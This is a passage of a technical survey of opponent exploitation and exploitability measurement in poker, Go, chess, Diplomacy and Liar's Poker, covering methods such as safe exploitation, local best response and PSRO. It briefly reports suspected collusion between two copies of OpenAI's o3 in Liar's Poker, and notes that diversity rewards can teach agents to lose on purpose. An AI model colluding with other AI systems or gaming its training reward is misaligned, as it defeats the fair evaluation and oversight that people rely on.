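No human opponent will play five million hands, so Johanson and Bowling examined what happens with less data, using a slightly over-aggressive program called Orange as the target. Orange could lose at most 28 mbb/g to a policy using the same merged hands. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the restricted response more exploitable and reduced its winnings against Orange. Even with a million hands, raising $p$ to high values still improved results against the model but worsened them against Orange.

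The source of the hands also mattered. The model defaulted to a call in any situation where the opponent had not been observed acting. Hands that Orange played against itself left many such gaps, because its own play never reached large parts of the game. A counter-policy could then learn to exploit these assumed calls instead of Orange's actual play. To avoid this, the researchers had to collect hands that Orange played against an opponent that never folded and chose randomly between calling and raising.

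Their solution, data-biased response, replaces the single probability $p$ with a separate one for each information set. Let $n_I$ be the number of times the opponent has acted at information set $I$ in the data. One version of the method makes the opponent follow the model there with probability

$$P(I) = P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{n_I + s},$$

where $P_{\max}$ sets the overall balance between profit and safety and $s$ is a constant, 1 in their tests. With $P_{\max}$ at 1, the probability is 0 after no observations, 0.5 after one and 0.9 after nine. Where there is no data, the opponent plays freely and the method prepares for the worst. Johanson and Bowling proved that, with $P_{\max}$ at 1, this is equivalent to assuming that a worst-case adversary has chosen one's initial beliefs about the opponent, with those beliefs worth at most $s$ observations at each information set.

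The new responses made smaller gains when data was scarce, but they stayed useful with any number of hands, including hands that Orange had played against itself. Even without the imaginary caller, a version that gave full weight to the model after a single observation still overfitted. Versions that required ten observations or increased the weight gradually did not overfit, even with $P_{\max}$ at 1.

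### Risking only the opponent's gifts

Both methods accept some exploitability from the first hand. In *Safe opponent exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) aimed to exploit opponents while keeping the equilibrium guarantee over the whole match. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) define safety as earning at least the game value in expectation. A player can meet this condition by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away.

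The player starts with equilibrium play and a budget of zero. When the opponent makes a play that loses on average against the player's policy, the player adds the expected loss to the budget. The budget depends on expected rather than actual winnings because a run of good cards is not evidence that the opponent made mistakes. The player may then use any policy whose exploitability is no greater than the budget. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the approach as a series of $\varepsilon$-safe best responses, with $\varepsilon$ changing during the match.

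According to Murgoci and colleagues, equilibrium play in Kuhn poker earns about 0.144 chips per hand against an opponent who never bets and folds to every bet. If the player could see all the cards after each hand, they would build up a budget of about two chips, on average, over fourteen hands. A player can lose at most two chips in a hand, so they could then safely try a full best response.

The opponent who plays only kings gives the player no such budget. An equilibrium policy would sometimes take each of that opponent's actions, so the opponent loses nothing on average against equilibrium play. The opponent's mistake is taking those actions at the wrong frequencies, and the player can profit from it only by leaving equilibrium first. The same is true of every opponent in rock-paper-scissors, so a player who insists on strict safety must always choose each move with equal probability.

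Allowing a small fixed loss changes this. *Best of Both*, a 2025 theoretical paper, covers games whose value is zero and in which the player has a safe policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. It shows how to keep the total expected loss below a constant, however long the match lasts, while winning from an exploitable opponent an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors meets the condition, so a player who accepts a fixed limit on expected loss can keep profiting from the rock-heavy player.

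A larger obstacle in real poker is that the original guarantee needs an exact equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini note that nobody can compute one for no-limit hold'em, so they measure safety against the worst case of whatever approximate policy the player has. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) takes a similar starting point. If $W(x)$ is the worst-case result of policy $x$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ that of the original policy, the player may use only policies with

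$$W(x) \ge v_{\text{ref}} - \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted loss. The limit also applies to hands that the player uses to gather information. Gathering it is difficult because folded cards stay hidden, so the player often cannot tell whether a fold was a mistake.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) changes the restricted response between hands as confidence in the model grows, and computes its exact worst case each time, which is possible only in games small enough to solve. For larger games, *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) notes that most earlier methods provided either safety or reliable exploitation, but not both.

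### How Libratus used its opponents' bets

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, learned from its opponents without trying to exploit them. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals over 20 days and won by 147 mbb/g. It was the first program to beat top players at this form of poker.

Players of no-limit hold'em can bet almost any amount, but Libratus computed its basic policy in a simplified version of the game with a limited selection of bet sizes. Earlier programs rounded any other bet to one of the sizes they knew. Opponents can exploit this because the right response to a bet depends on its size. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm instead compute a new policy for the rest of the hand based on the actual bet. They report that this works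 significantly better than rounding, and that repeating it as the hand continues leads to far lower exploitability.

Early in a hand, too much of the game remained for Libratus to solve during play, so it still rounded unfamiliar bets. The professionals looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, the system selected bets that they had used often and that were far from the sizes it already covered. It computed near-equilibrium responses to those bets and added them to its policy for the following days.

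It therefore used the professionals' bets to decide where to improve, but its new responses did not depend on how they tended to play. Modeling each of them would have been hard anyway, because the match averaged 30,000 hands per professional, and restricted Nash response had needed at least 100,000 in the simpler limit game.

Each repair Libratus made was a response to an unusual opening bet, meant to hold up against anyone who made that bet with any selection of hands. A counter-policy for the four professionals might have failed as soon as they changed their play. But Libratus repaired its strategy only for bet sizes these opponents had used. It would still have rounded other sizes as before, at least until it had repaired those too.

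The match result doesn't show how much the repairs helped. Nobody tested an unrepaired copy against the same professionals, and Libratus also had a strong basic policy and solved the later part of each hand as it played. Nobody could calculate its exploitability exactly before and after the repairs, either. The method was a form of patching in how it chose where to work, but each patch covered every opponent who reached that part of the game.

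### StratFormer and AlphaExploitem

Two systems from 2026 return to direct exploitation. Both use transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to adjust to an opponent based on the session's history, without further training. Both were tested on small games.

Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer, the Leduc poker agent from *StratFormer*, against 50 flawed opponents. They made these by taking an equilibrium policy and shifting its probabilities towards more calling, folding or raising. During the first phase of training, the agent played equilibrium poker while learning to predict its opponent's actions. In the second it learned from a mixture of equilibrium and best-response play. The weight on equilibrium was

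$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. The agent learned only from the best response when the opponent's exploitability was 0.40 or more.

StratFormer played 12 opponents it had not met before, covering six styles at two strengths. It won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals, doing better against eight opponents and worse against four. Most of the average gain came from one opponent, an extreme raiser, against whom StratFormer gained 0.821. The average gain over the other 11 was about 0.04. StratFormer did worst against a player who called slightly too often, winning 0.171 less than the equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded.

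The choice of opponents also put equilibrium play at a disadvantage. Caen and colleagues changed only decisions where the equilibrium policy mixed several actions. Like the Kuhn player who plays only kings, such opponents give away almost nothing to an equilibrium player. The equilibrium player's average results against the 12 opponents ranged from −0.047 to +0.041, including against the extreme raiser, whose exploitability was 1.26. Opponents who make blunders would have narrowed the gap between equilibrium and exploitative play.

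AlphaExploitem faced cruder opponents. Murgoci and colleagues started from AlphaHoldem, a 2022 program that trains against a population of its own best past versions, and added a network that reads all earlier hands against the current opponent. They also trained the new program against a buffer of other past versions and against hand-written players with fixed flaws, seven for Kuhn poker and eight for Leduc. The test set had seven more players for Kuhn and twelve for Leduc, none of them seen in training.

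The table gives average winnings per hand, in chips for Kuhn and big blinds for Leduc. The "no history" column shows results for the same trained agent with earlier hands hidden from it. The last column shows what a best responder to each opponent would win, averaged over the opponents.

| Opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem, no history | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
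| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, unseen | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, unseen | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding the history removed most of AlphaExploitem's advantage over equilibrium play, so the agent was evidently adapting to each opponent. It exploited unseen opponents less fully than familiar ones. In Leduc it won about 72% of what was available from familiar players and 60% from new ones, and in Kuhn the share dropped from over 90% to about half. Murgoci and colleagues emphasise that it won slightly more from the unseen Leduc opponents than from the familiar ones, but the unseen opponents were also easier to exploit.

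The gains held only partly against new opponents, and the new opponents were often similar to the old ones. The researchers describe the unseen Leduc players as new combinations or variations of the training styles. One is a milder version of the training player that almost always raises, and it bets or raises 75% of the time instead of 95%. StratFormer's test opponents came from the same generator as its training opponents, with different random seeds. Neither experiment included human players or opponents trained to exploit the agent.

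The agents' exploitability is unknown because neither group measured it. Both reported results against equilibrium play instead. StratFormer lost 0.05 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player on the same deals, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc. Caen and colleagues call this "near-equilibrium safety", but a match against equilibrium play can miss a large weakness, such as that of the Kuhn player who never bluffs. When Caen and colleagues trained a version without the weight on equilibrium, it made about the same average gain, 0.102, and lost 0.101 to equilibrium play. Those figures come from a smaller test, but they suggest that the extra risk did not increase the gain.

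An opponent could also exploit the way an agent adapts, by raising wildly until the agent adjusts and then switching to a policy that beats the adjustment. A fixed policy doesn't have this weakness. During training, AlphaExploitem played against past versions of itself that adapted, and its Kuhn poker tests included one player who changed style every 50 hands. But no test opponent timed its switches to profit from the agent's response, and Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work.

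## Trained exploiters as a measuring tool, from 2017

In games too large to compute an exact best response, such as no-limit hold'em, researchers build an opponent that approximates one, have it play the program many times and report its average winnings. This average is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. It can be far below the true value, and readers can't tell how far from the average alone.

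### Local best response

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling described local best response, a common method for poker, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. It involves no training, but it requires the probability that the target program would take each action with each hand. At the start of a hand, it assigns equal probability to every pair of cards the target could hold. After each of the target's actions, it multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the target would take that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the target always raises with two aces but raises with a seven and a two only one time in ten, a raise multiplies the odds of the aces against the weaker hand by ten.

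Local best response then compares its options, assuming that neither player will bet again after this action. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call and $w$ the chance of winning at showdown. A call is worth

$$wP - (1-w)c.$$

A bet of $b$ chips beyond the call may make the target fold, with probability $f$. If the target continues, it will tend to hold better cards, so the chance of winning changes to $w'$. The bet is worth

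$$fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\right].$$

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is nothing to call and $w$ is 0.4, so checking is worth 40 chips. If a bet of 100 would make the target fold 60% of the time and $w'$ is 0.25, betting is worth 60 + 0.4 × (50 − 75) = 50 chips. Local best response would therefore bet with the weaker hand, because this target folds too often. If the target folded only half the time and $w'$ stayed the same, betting would be worth 37.5 chips and local best response would check.

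Local best response is greedy because it looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls, with 200 big blinds each, it bets everything as soon as it becomes the favourite, and it won 34 big blinds per hand. A best responder waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything whenever it is the favourite, which wins about 50. When Lisý and Bowling made local best response check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

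The same restriction mattered even more against competition programs. Local best response won 574 mbb/g from the 2014 version of Hyperborean with 56 bet sizes available from the start. It won 4,675 mbb/g when it was allowed to bet only in the last two rounds. Early bets often made Hyperborean fold before it could make a bigger mistake.

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean and the programs that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot and Act1. With its best setting against each program, local best response won between 3,302 and 5,062 mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses only 750 mbb/g. The competition's top three programs had finished within 24 mbb/g of one another in their matches, so the match results did not reveal losses this large. Act1 had lost to Slumbot but was less exploitable by this measure.

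Most of the losses came from merging similar hands. Local best response still won at least 2,597 mbb/g from each program when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips. The programs' simplified games almost always included those bets, so the programs rarely had to round an unfamiliar bet to a familiar one.

### DeepStack and attacks that fail

Lisý and Bowling also tested Full Cards, a program that distinguished every hand but modeled only pot-sized and all-in bets. They used stacks of 100 big blinds to keep the computation manageable. A full best response restricted to the same bets would win 90 mbb/g from Full Cards, but local best response lost 536. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2,403, because Full Cards had to round the bets it didn't model. With only five sizes, most of which Full Cards didn't model, local best response still won 1,849.

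DeepStack, a program that Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe, avoids both merging hands and rounding the opponent's bets. At each decision it computes a new policy from the actual cards and bets, using neural networks to estimate what positions beyond the current betting round are worth. Its designers proved a limit on the exploitability of this method:

$$\varepsilon < k_1\delta + k_2/\sqrt{T},$$

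where $\delta$ bounds the networks' error, $T$ is the number of iterations of counterfactual regret minimization and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The version that played in real time considered only a few bet sizes in its calculations, which voided the guarantee. It won 492 mbb/g from 33 professionals over 44,852 hands in late 2016, but a match result couldn't replace the lost guarantee.

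Moravčík and colleagues therefore tested DeepStack with local best response. The table gives the exploiter's winnings in mbb/g. In the last two columns, the exploiter could bet only in the last two rounds.

| Target | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 250 | 750 | 750 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
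| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

The first two columns are no evidence that DeepStack is safer than Full Cards, which did clearly worse only when the exploiter had the widest choice of bets. In a fourth setting, aimed at the round where DeepStack depends most on its networks, the exploiter lost 602. Moravčík and colleagues say that these results do not prove DeepStack flawless, but that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the older programs required. The results are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large errors common in those programs. They are much weaker evidence about any flaw that takes two coordinated bets to exploit, because local best response never plans a second bet.

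The size of the exploiter's loss has little meaning either. Exploitability can never be below zero, so a result of −383 adds no information. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fold-or-call version lost 434 mbb/g to the paper's own program and 951 to another, Supremus, but Supremus isn't necessarily less exploitable.

Student of Games is a single algorithm that learned chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive. In Leduc poker and on a small Scotland Yard map, Schmid and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, without training an exploiter. The program searches during play and one search can affect the next, so they first had to decide what to measure. They built 50 complete policies, each with a different random seed, by running the search at every position from the start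 of the game onwards, and calculated each policy's exploitability. Both longer training and more search during play reduced exploitability. These results support the method, but they don't show how exploitable the program is in full no-limit hold'em, where the researchers had only the fold-or-call test.

### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb made for poker. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an exploiter that can play almost any two-player zero-sum game. Like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game.

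In a poker game, the exploiter starts each decision by using the target's policy and past actions to calculate the probability of each hand the target could hold. It draws a hand according to these probabilities, simulates play from there and uses the network to estimate the value of the position where the simulation stops. After 800 simulations, each with a new draw, it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. The network then trains to predict the search's choices and the final results of games, which improves later searches. The exploiter doesn't simulate from the target's actual cards, although that would be easier, because a best responder can't see them.

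In small games, the researchers could check the method against exact values. For random play in Leduc, the true NashConv was 4.74. A version that stored a separate value for each situation estimated 4.72, while the neural-network version, the kind that larger games require, estimated 4.07. For their trained Leduc agent, the true NashConv was 4.78, and the neural-network version estimated 4.46. Its estimates therefore made the trained agent look 0.39 more exploitable than random play, when the true difference was only 0.04. Even fairly close estimates can exaggerate the difference between two agents when the exploiter learns to beat one more fully than the other.

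Timbers and colleagues also compared the learned exploiter with local best response, using three simple hold'em players whose exploitability is known. The figures are NashConv in big blinds per hand.

| Target | Learned exploiter | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Random actions | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

These results are evidently for limit hold'em, although they call the game no-limit in their paper. The exact NashConv values for folding and calling are twice the exploitability that Johanson and colleagues computed for limit hold'em (750 and 1,163 mbb/g), as they should be.

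Which exploiter won more depended on the opponent. Local best response assumes that play will continue with checks and calls, which is how the always-calling player behaves. Winning as much as possible from a random player requires planning several actions ahead, which only the learned exploiter does. Using only local best response would have underestimated the random player's exploitability by more than a third, and using only the learned exploiter would have underestimated the always-calling player's by almost a third.

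This generality makes the learned exploiter slow. In Leduc it needed 150 seconds, about five million times as long as an exact calculation. Timbers and colleagues recommend exact calculation wherever it is feasible and see no reason to abandon local best response in poker.

### Chess and Go

The researchers trained their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go, then trained exploiters against them. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat a copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but not copies saved after 100,000 or more. Three further runs gave similar results.

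The later chess agents were not especially strong. The finished agent could beat level 5 of the chess engine Stockfish, but no higher level. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it started with an untrained network and never won a game, so it had no successes to learn from. An exploiter that never starts learning gets the same score as one that faces a perfect player.

The Go agent was much stronger. Even without search, it won every game against two established programs, Pachi and GNU Go. But the exploiter learned to beat it reliably, no matter how much search the agent used.

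The exploiter won by taking advantage of the scoring rules. A Go game ends when both players pass, and human players then remove stones that could not have avoided capture, but most computer Go environments don't. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed in a position that it would have won under human scoring but lost under the computer's. The agent's network predicted a win with complete confidence. In one game, a longer search reduced its estimate to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a win, but by then the search had tried passing so often that the agent passed anyway.

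Timbers and colleagues suggest that the agent had seen boards like these only early in its training and had since forgotten how to handle them. It lost under the rules it was playing by, so the exploit was real. But this result is weaker evidence of how well the agent understands Go than a loss in which its stones were captured would be. Attacks on the Go program KataGo later raised the same question.

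### Diplomacy and Liar's Poker

In games with more than two players, researchers usually train one exploiter and fill the other seats with copies of the target. The board game Diplomacy has seven players who all move their units at once. A turn can have between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of moves, so even finding the best reply for one turn is infeasible.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) introduced sampled best response, an approximation for Diplomacy without negotiation. The method draws a limited set of candidate moves from one policy and a sample of the opponents' moves from another. It then tries every candidate against the same sample, uses a network to estimate the value of each resulting position, and picks the candidate with the best average. It looks only one turn ahead and can't find a good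 reply that isn't among the candidates.

Anthony and colleagues used these responses to train better agents and proposed a measure they called few-shot exploitability. Training reduced it, but the agents remained "fairly exploitable" despite clearly beating the previous best programs.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, an agent for a reduced form of Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns to bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands, or to challenge the last bid. If both opponents challenge, the bidder can stand by the bid or raise it once. The bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the final bid is right, and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong.

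The researchers trained a separate exploiter for each seat against two frozen copies of Solly. Each exploiter was a small neural network that trained for a million steps. Against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters won an average of about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2. Against much later versions they won about 0.25, with no material difference between seats.

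When three copies of Solly play one another, their winnings sum to zero, so the exploiters' winnings, added over the three seats, are a lower bound on NashConv. For the later versions, this bound is about 0.75. NashConv covers only one player deviating at a time, and a single exploiter facing two Sollys can't test how Solly fares against two opponents who work together. When Dewey and colleagues had Solly play two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, one copy gained 15 units per 100 rounds, mostly from the other copy, and Solly lost 3. They suspect a subtle form of collusion, because each copy's bids revealed its hand to the other.

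The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 shows that Solly became harder for this exploiter to beat. Some of the fall probably reflects fewer mistakes, since Solly was also competitive with experienced human players. But each exploiter trained for the same million steps, and some of Solly's remaining mistakes may have taken longer to find. Dewey and colleagues tried a network with hidden layers four times as large and found no improvement, so network size was probably not the limit. They did not report results for much longer training or for a different learning algorithm.

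### What the result depends on

The tests differed in almost everything that could affect the exploiter's success.

| Test | What the exploiter could use | Starting point | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisý and Bowling, hold'em | Target's action probabilities for every hand | A fixed rule | 100,000 hands per setting, no training |
| Timbers and colleagues, chess and Go | Target's network, during search | An untrained network | 68 specialised processors for a day |
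| Dewey and colleagues, Liar's Poker | Games against frozen copies of the target | A small network | 1 million steps per seat |

The Go results show that the outcome of a test can depend on how long the exploiter trains. When the target used more search, the exploiter took significantly longer to find a winning method, but it eventually found one at every level tested. If the researchers had stopped training earlier, they could have concluded that search had protected the agent. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the amount of training needed as a separate measure, since exploitability doesn't reflect how hard an attack is to find.

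Access to the target helps an exploiter, but that access can be incomplete. In chess and Go, the exploiter's search predicted replies from the target's raw network, but in actual games the target searched before moving, so the exploiter planned against a somewhat different and weaker player. In games with hidden information, both local best response and the method of Timbers and colleagues have to track the probability of everything the target might be hiding. This is easy for the 1,326 possible hands in hold'em but impossible in games with far more hidden possibilities. An exploiter that learns only by playing avoids this problem but has less information.

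The chess exploiter might have succeeded if its network had started with some knowledge of chess. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training it on games that the target plays against itself. The starting point also matters for sampled best response, because stronger candidate moves make a stronger exploiter.

### Comparing published figures

Local best response can give very different figures for the same program, depending on which actions it can use. Slumbot lost 522 mbb/g to the fold-or-call version and 4,020 to the version with pot-sized and all-in bets. Schmid and colleagues use the smaller figure when they compare Slumbot with their own program, because they ran the fold-or-call test. They label its margin of error, ±50, as one standard error, but Lisý and Bowling gave it as a 95% confidence interval, which is about two standard errors either side.

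Results are even harder to compare across games. They are reported in units with no common scale, such as thousandths of a big blind, units per round and the share of Go games won, and authors define exploitability differently. Dividing each result by the largest possible win would put them on one scale, but it wouldn't correct for one exploiter having had far more training or better access than another.

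A fair report would identify the exact version of the target, how much search it used, and the rules of play and scoring. It would describe the exploiter's algorithm, starting point, access and total training, including failed attempts. A graph of winnings against training would show whether the exploiter was still improving when training stopped. Researchers should also run the same exploiter on a target of known exploitability, as Timbers and colleagues did in Leduc, so that readers can judge how much it tends to miss. If they try many settings and report the best, they should measure the final result on new games, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. They should also explain how the exploiter wins, because without that explanation nobody could have known that the Go result depended on how dead stones were scored.

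To compare an agent before and after a change, researchers need to train a new exploiter against each version with the same budget, preferably several times. This applies to both league-trained agents and poker programs. If the exploiter trained against the changed agent wins less, they should train it for longer before concluding that the change removed a weakness. If it takes ten times as long to train but ends up winning the same amount, the weakness is harder to find, but the agent's exploitability may not have fallen at all.

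## Building a population by adding best responses, from 2003

An exploiter can help improve an agent as well as test it. The simplest plan is to train the agent to beat the exploiter, train a new exploiter against the result, and repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces a cycle in which each policy loses every round to the next policy.

Self-play, in which an agent trains against its current self, can fail in the same way even if the agent changes its action probabilities gradually. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that simple self-play generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically in games with hidden information. The agent keeps beating its latest opponent but may start losing to opponents it used to beat. Many researchers have therefore kept old policies as training opponents. In rock-paper-scissors,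 for example, an agent that faces all three moves equally often gains nothing by switching from one move to another.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, computes a best response to the average of all previous policies. A player that starts with rock then plays paper twice and scissors three times, if it breaks the one tie in favor of scissors. The average over these six rounds is 1/6 rock, 1/3 paper and 1/2 scissors, which has an exploitability of 1/6. The latest policy, pure scissors, has an exploitability of 1. To use the average, the player picks one past policy at random before each game and follows it for the whole game.

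In two-player zero-sum games, the average approaches equilibrium, but often slowly. Rudolph and colleagues ran an exact version for 512 iterations on four small board games with hidden moves. In three of them, the result was about 7, 9 and 18 times as exploitable as that of counterfactual regret minimization after the same number of iterations. Despite this slow convergence, later programs adapted the idea, including AlphaStar, which used a version of it to choose training opponents.

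### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight, including poor early ones. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, chose the weights by solving a small game instead. They wanted to plan a robot's route through a building where an adversary had hidden sensors. There were far too many routes to list, but a standard path-finding program could quickly find the best route against any fixed mixture of sensor positions. The researchers called such a program an oracle, and their method, double oracle, uses one for each player:

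1. Give each player a population of one policy, chosen arbitrarily.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players may use only the policies in their populations. This gives each player a mixture of policies.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other player's mixture, searching every policy in the full game.
4. If both best responses are already in the populations, stop. Otherwise, add them and return to step 2.

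The table follows the method in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with only rock.

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | None wins anything | 0 |

Adding paper fixes the weakness that the first best response found, so the player now ties every round against constant paper instead of losing. But exploitability is still 1, because constant scissors now wins every round. It falls to 0 only when scissors joins the population. Each new best response fixes one weakness, and the mixture is safe only once no policy outside the population can beat it.

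McMahan and colleagues proved that double oracle reaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of policies, provided that the payoffs and best responses are exact. Every round except the last adds at least one new policy, so the process must stop. When it does, neither player can gain by switching to any policy in the full game, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium. Until then, the two best responses give an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game. The gap between these bounds is the NashConv of the current mixtures, so a user can stop once it is small enough.

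In the worst case, the populations grow to include every policy. This happens in rock-paper-scissors because its only equilibrium uses all three moves. In the robot problem, the populations stayed far smaller than the full set of policies. On one map with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game directly took almost two and a half hours, partly because the solver ran low on memory.

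### Policy-space response oracles

Exact best responses and payoffs are out of reach in most large games. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the payoffs from sample games and trains approximate best responses by reinforcement learning:

1. Give each player a population of one policy, which chooses actions at random.
2. Play a batch of games between each pair of policies that have not met, and record the average results in a table.
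3. Use the table to compute a mixture over each player's population.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, with a new draw for each game.
5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines which older method PSRO resembles. Putting all the weight on the newest policy brings back the cycle, equal weights give fictitious play, and an equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may learn nothing about situations that equilibrium play never reaches, so they gave every policy in the population a minimum chance of being chosen as an opponent.

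"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" (2017) tested whether training against a population helps agents play unfamiliar opponents in laser tag, where two players score points by hitting each other with beams of light. Agents first trained in pairs without a population, with a different random seed for each pair, and then played agents from other pairs. Their combined score was 34% lower than with their training partners on the smallest map, and 72% lower on the largest. With a parallel version of PSRO that trained ten levels of policies, the drops were only 5.5% and 15%.

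This is a gain in generality, but all the unfamiliar opponents came from the same training method, and none had trained specifically to beat the agents it met.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

The proof for double oracle depends on finding a best response whenever one exists. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), points out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and may still fail to find a good response. If training finds nothing that beats the current mixture, the mixture may be an equilibrium or the training may have failed. The exploiter that never won a game against Timbers and colleagues' chess agent would have added nothing useful to a population, no matter how exploitable that agent was.

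Filling the table of results also takes a lot of computation. With 100 policies per player, the table has 10,000 entries. At 1,000 games per entry, the default that Rudolph and colleagues took from OpenSpiel, filling it takes ten million games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main use of computation and tries to do without them.

A more basic problem is the number of policies. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game, even with perfect best responses. For game trees like those of poker, their proof assumes that the algorithm breaks ties between equally good responses or equilibria in the worst possible way. For another broad class of games with hidden information, the result holds however the algorithm breaks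 ties.

Lanctot and colleagues saw progress slow in practice too. When they compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but levelled off at a higher value. They suggest this is because PSRO picks a whole policy at the start of each game, while neural fictitious self-play learns an average policy and can choose more accurate action probabilities late in a hand.

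Exploitability can also rise from one round to the next. Suppose scissors wins 3 points against paper in rock-paper-scissors, and every other win is worth 1. Double oracle still moves from always playing rock to always playing paper, which raises exploitability from 1 to 3. Adding scissors then brings it to 0. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the players' combined exploitability rises from 2 to 4.

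The population often contains a safer mixture than the one double oracle selects. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who has only rock and paper could play rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 of the time, which has an exploitability of 1/3. Double oracle always plays paper, because it solves the game as if the opponent also had only rock and paper. McAleer and colleagues proposed anytime double oracle, which restricts one player at a time to their population and lets the opponent use any policy in the full game. Exploitability then never rises, and in this example it goes from 1 to 1/3 to 0. The poker method CFR-BR was safer for the same reason. However, games with an unrestricted player are harder to solve.

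Even with exact best responses, PSRO's guarantees do not hold in games with more than two players or with payoffs that don't sum to zero. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes this limitation and explores other ways to choose the mixture and the responses.

### How varied a population has to be

Adding policies that resemble existing ones achieves little. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) describe variety geometrically. They treat a policy's average results against each opponent in a population as the coordinates of a point. The set of points that a player can reach by mixing policies is the gamescape. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, whereas rock and ten slight variations on it form a tight cluster. They also propose a version of PSRO designed to find strategically different policies. *Modelling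 Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) argues that a method that fails to find a diverse set gets trapped in a local cycle of strategies that is easy to exploit.

But policies can differ without being useful. Suppose rock-paper-scissors allowed a player to resign. A policy that always resigned would have results unlike any other policy's, so adding it would enlarge the gamescape, but no sensible mixture would include it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, warn that rewarding this kind of variety can teach agents to lose on purpose.

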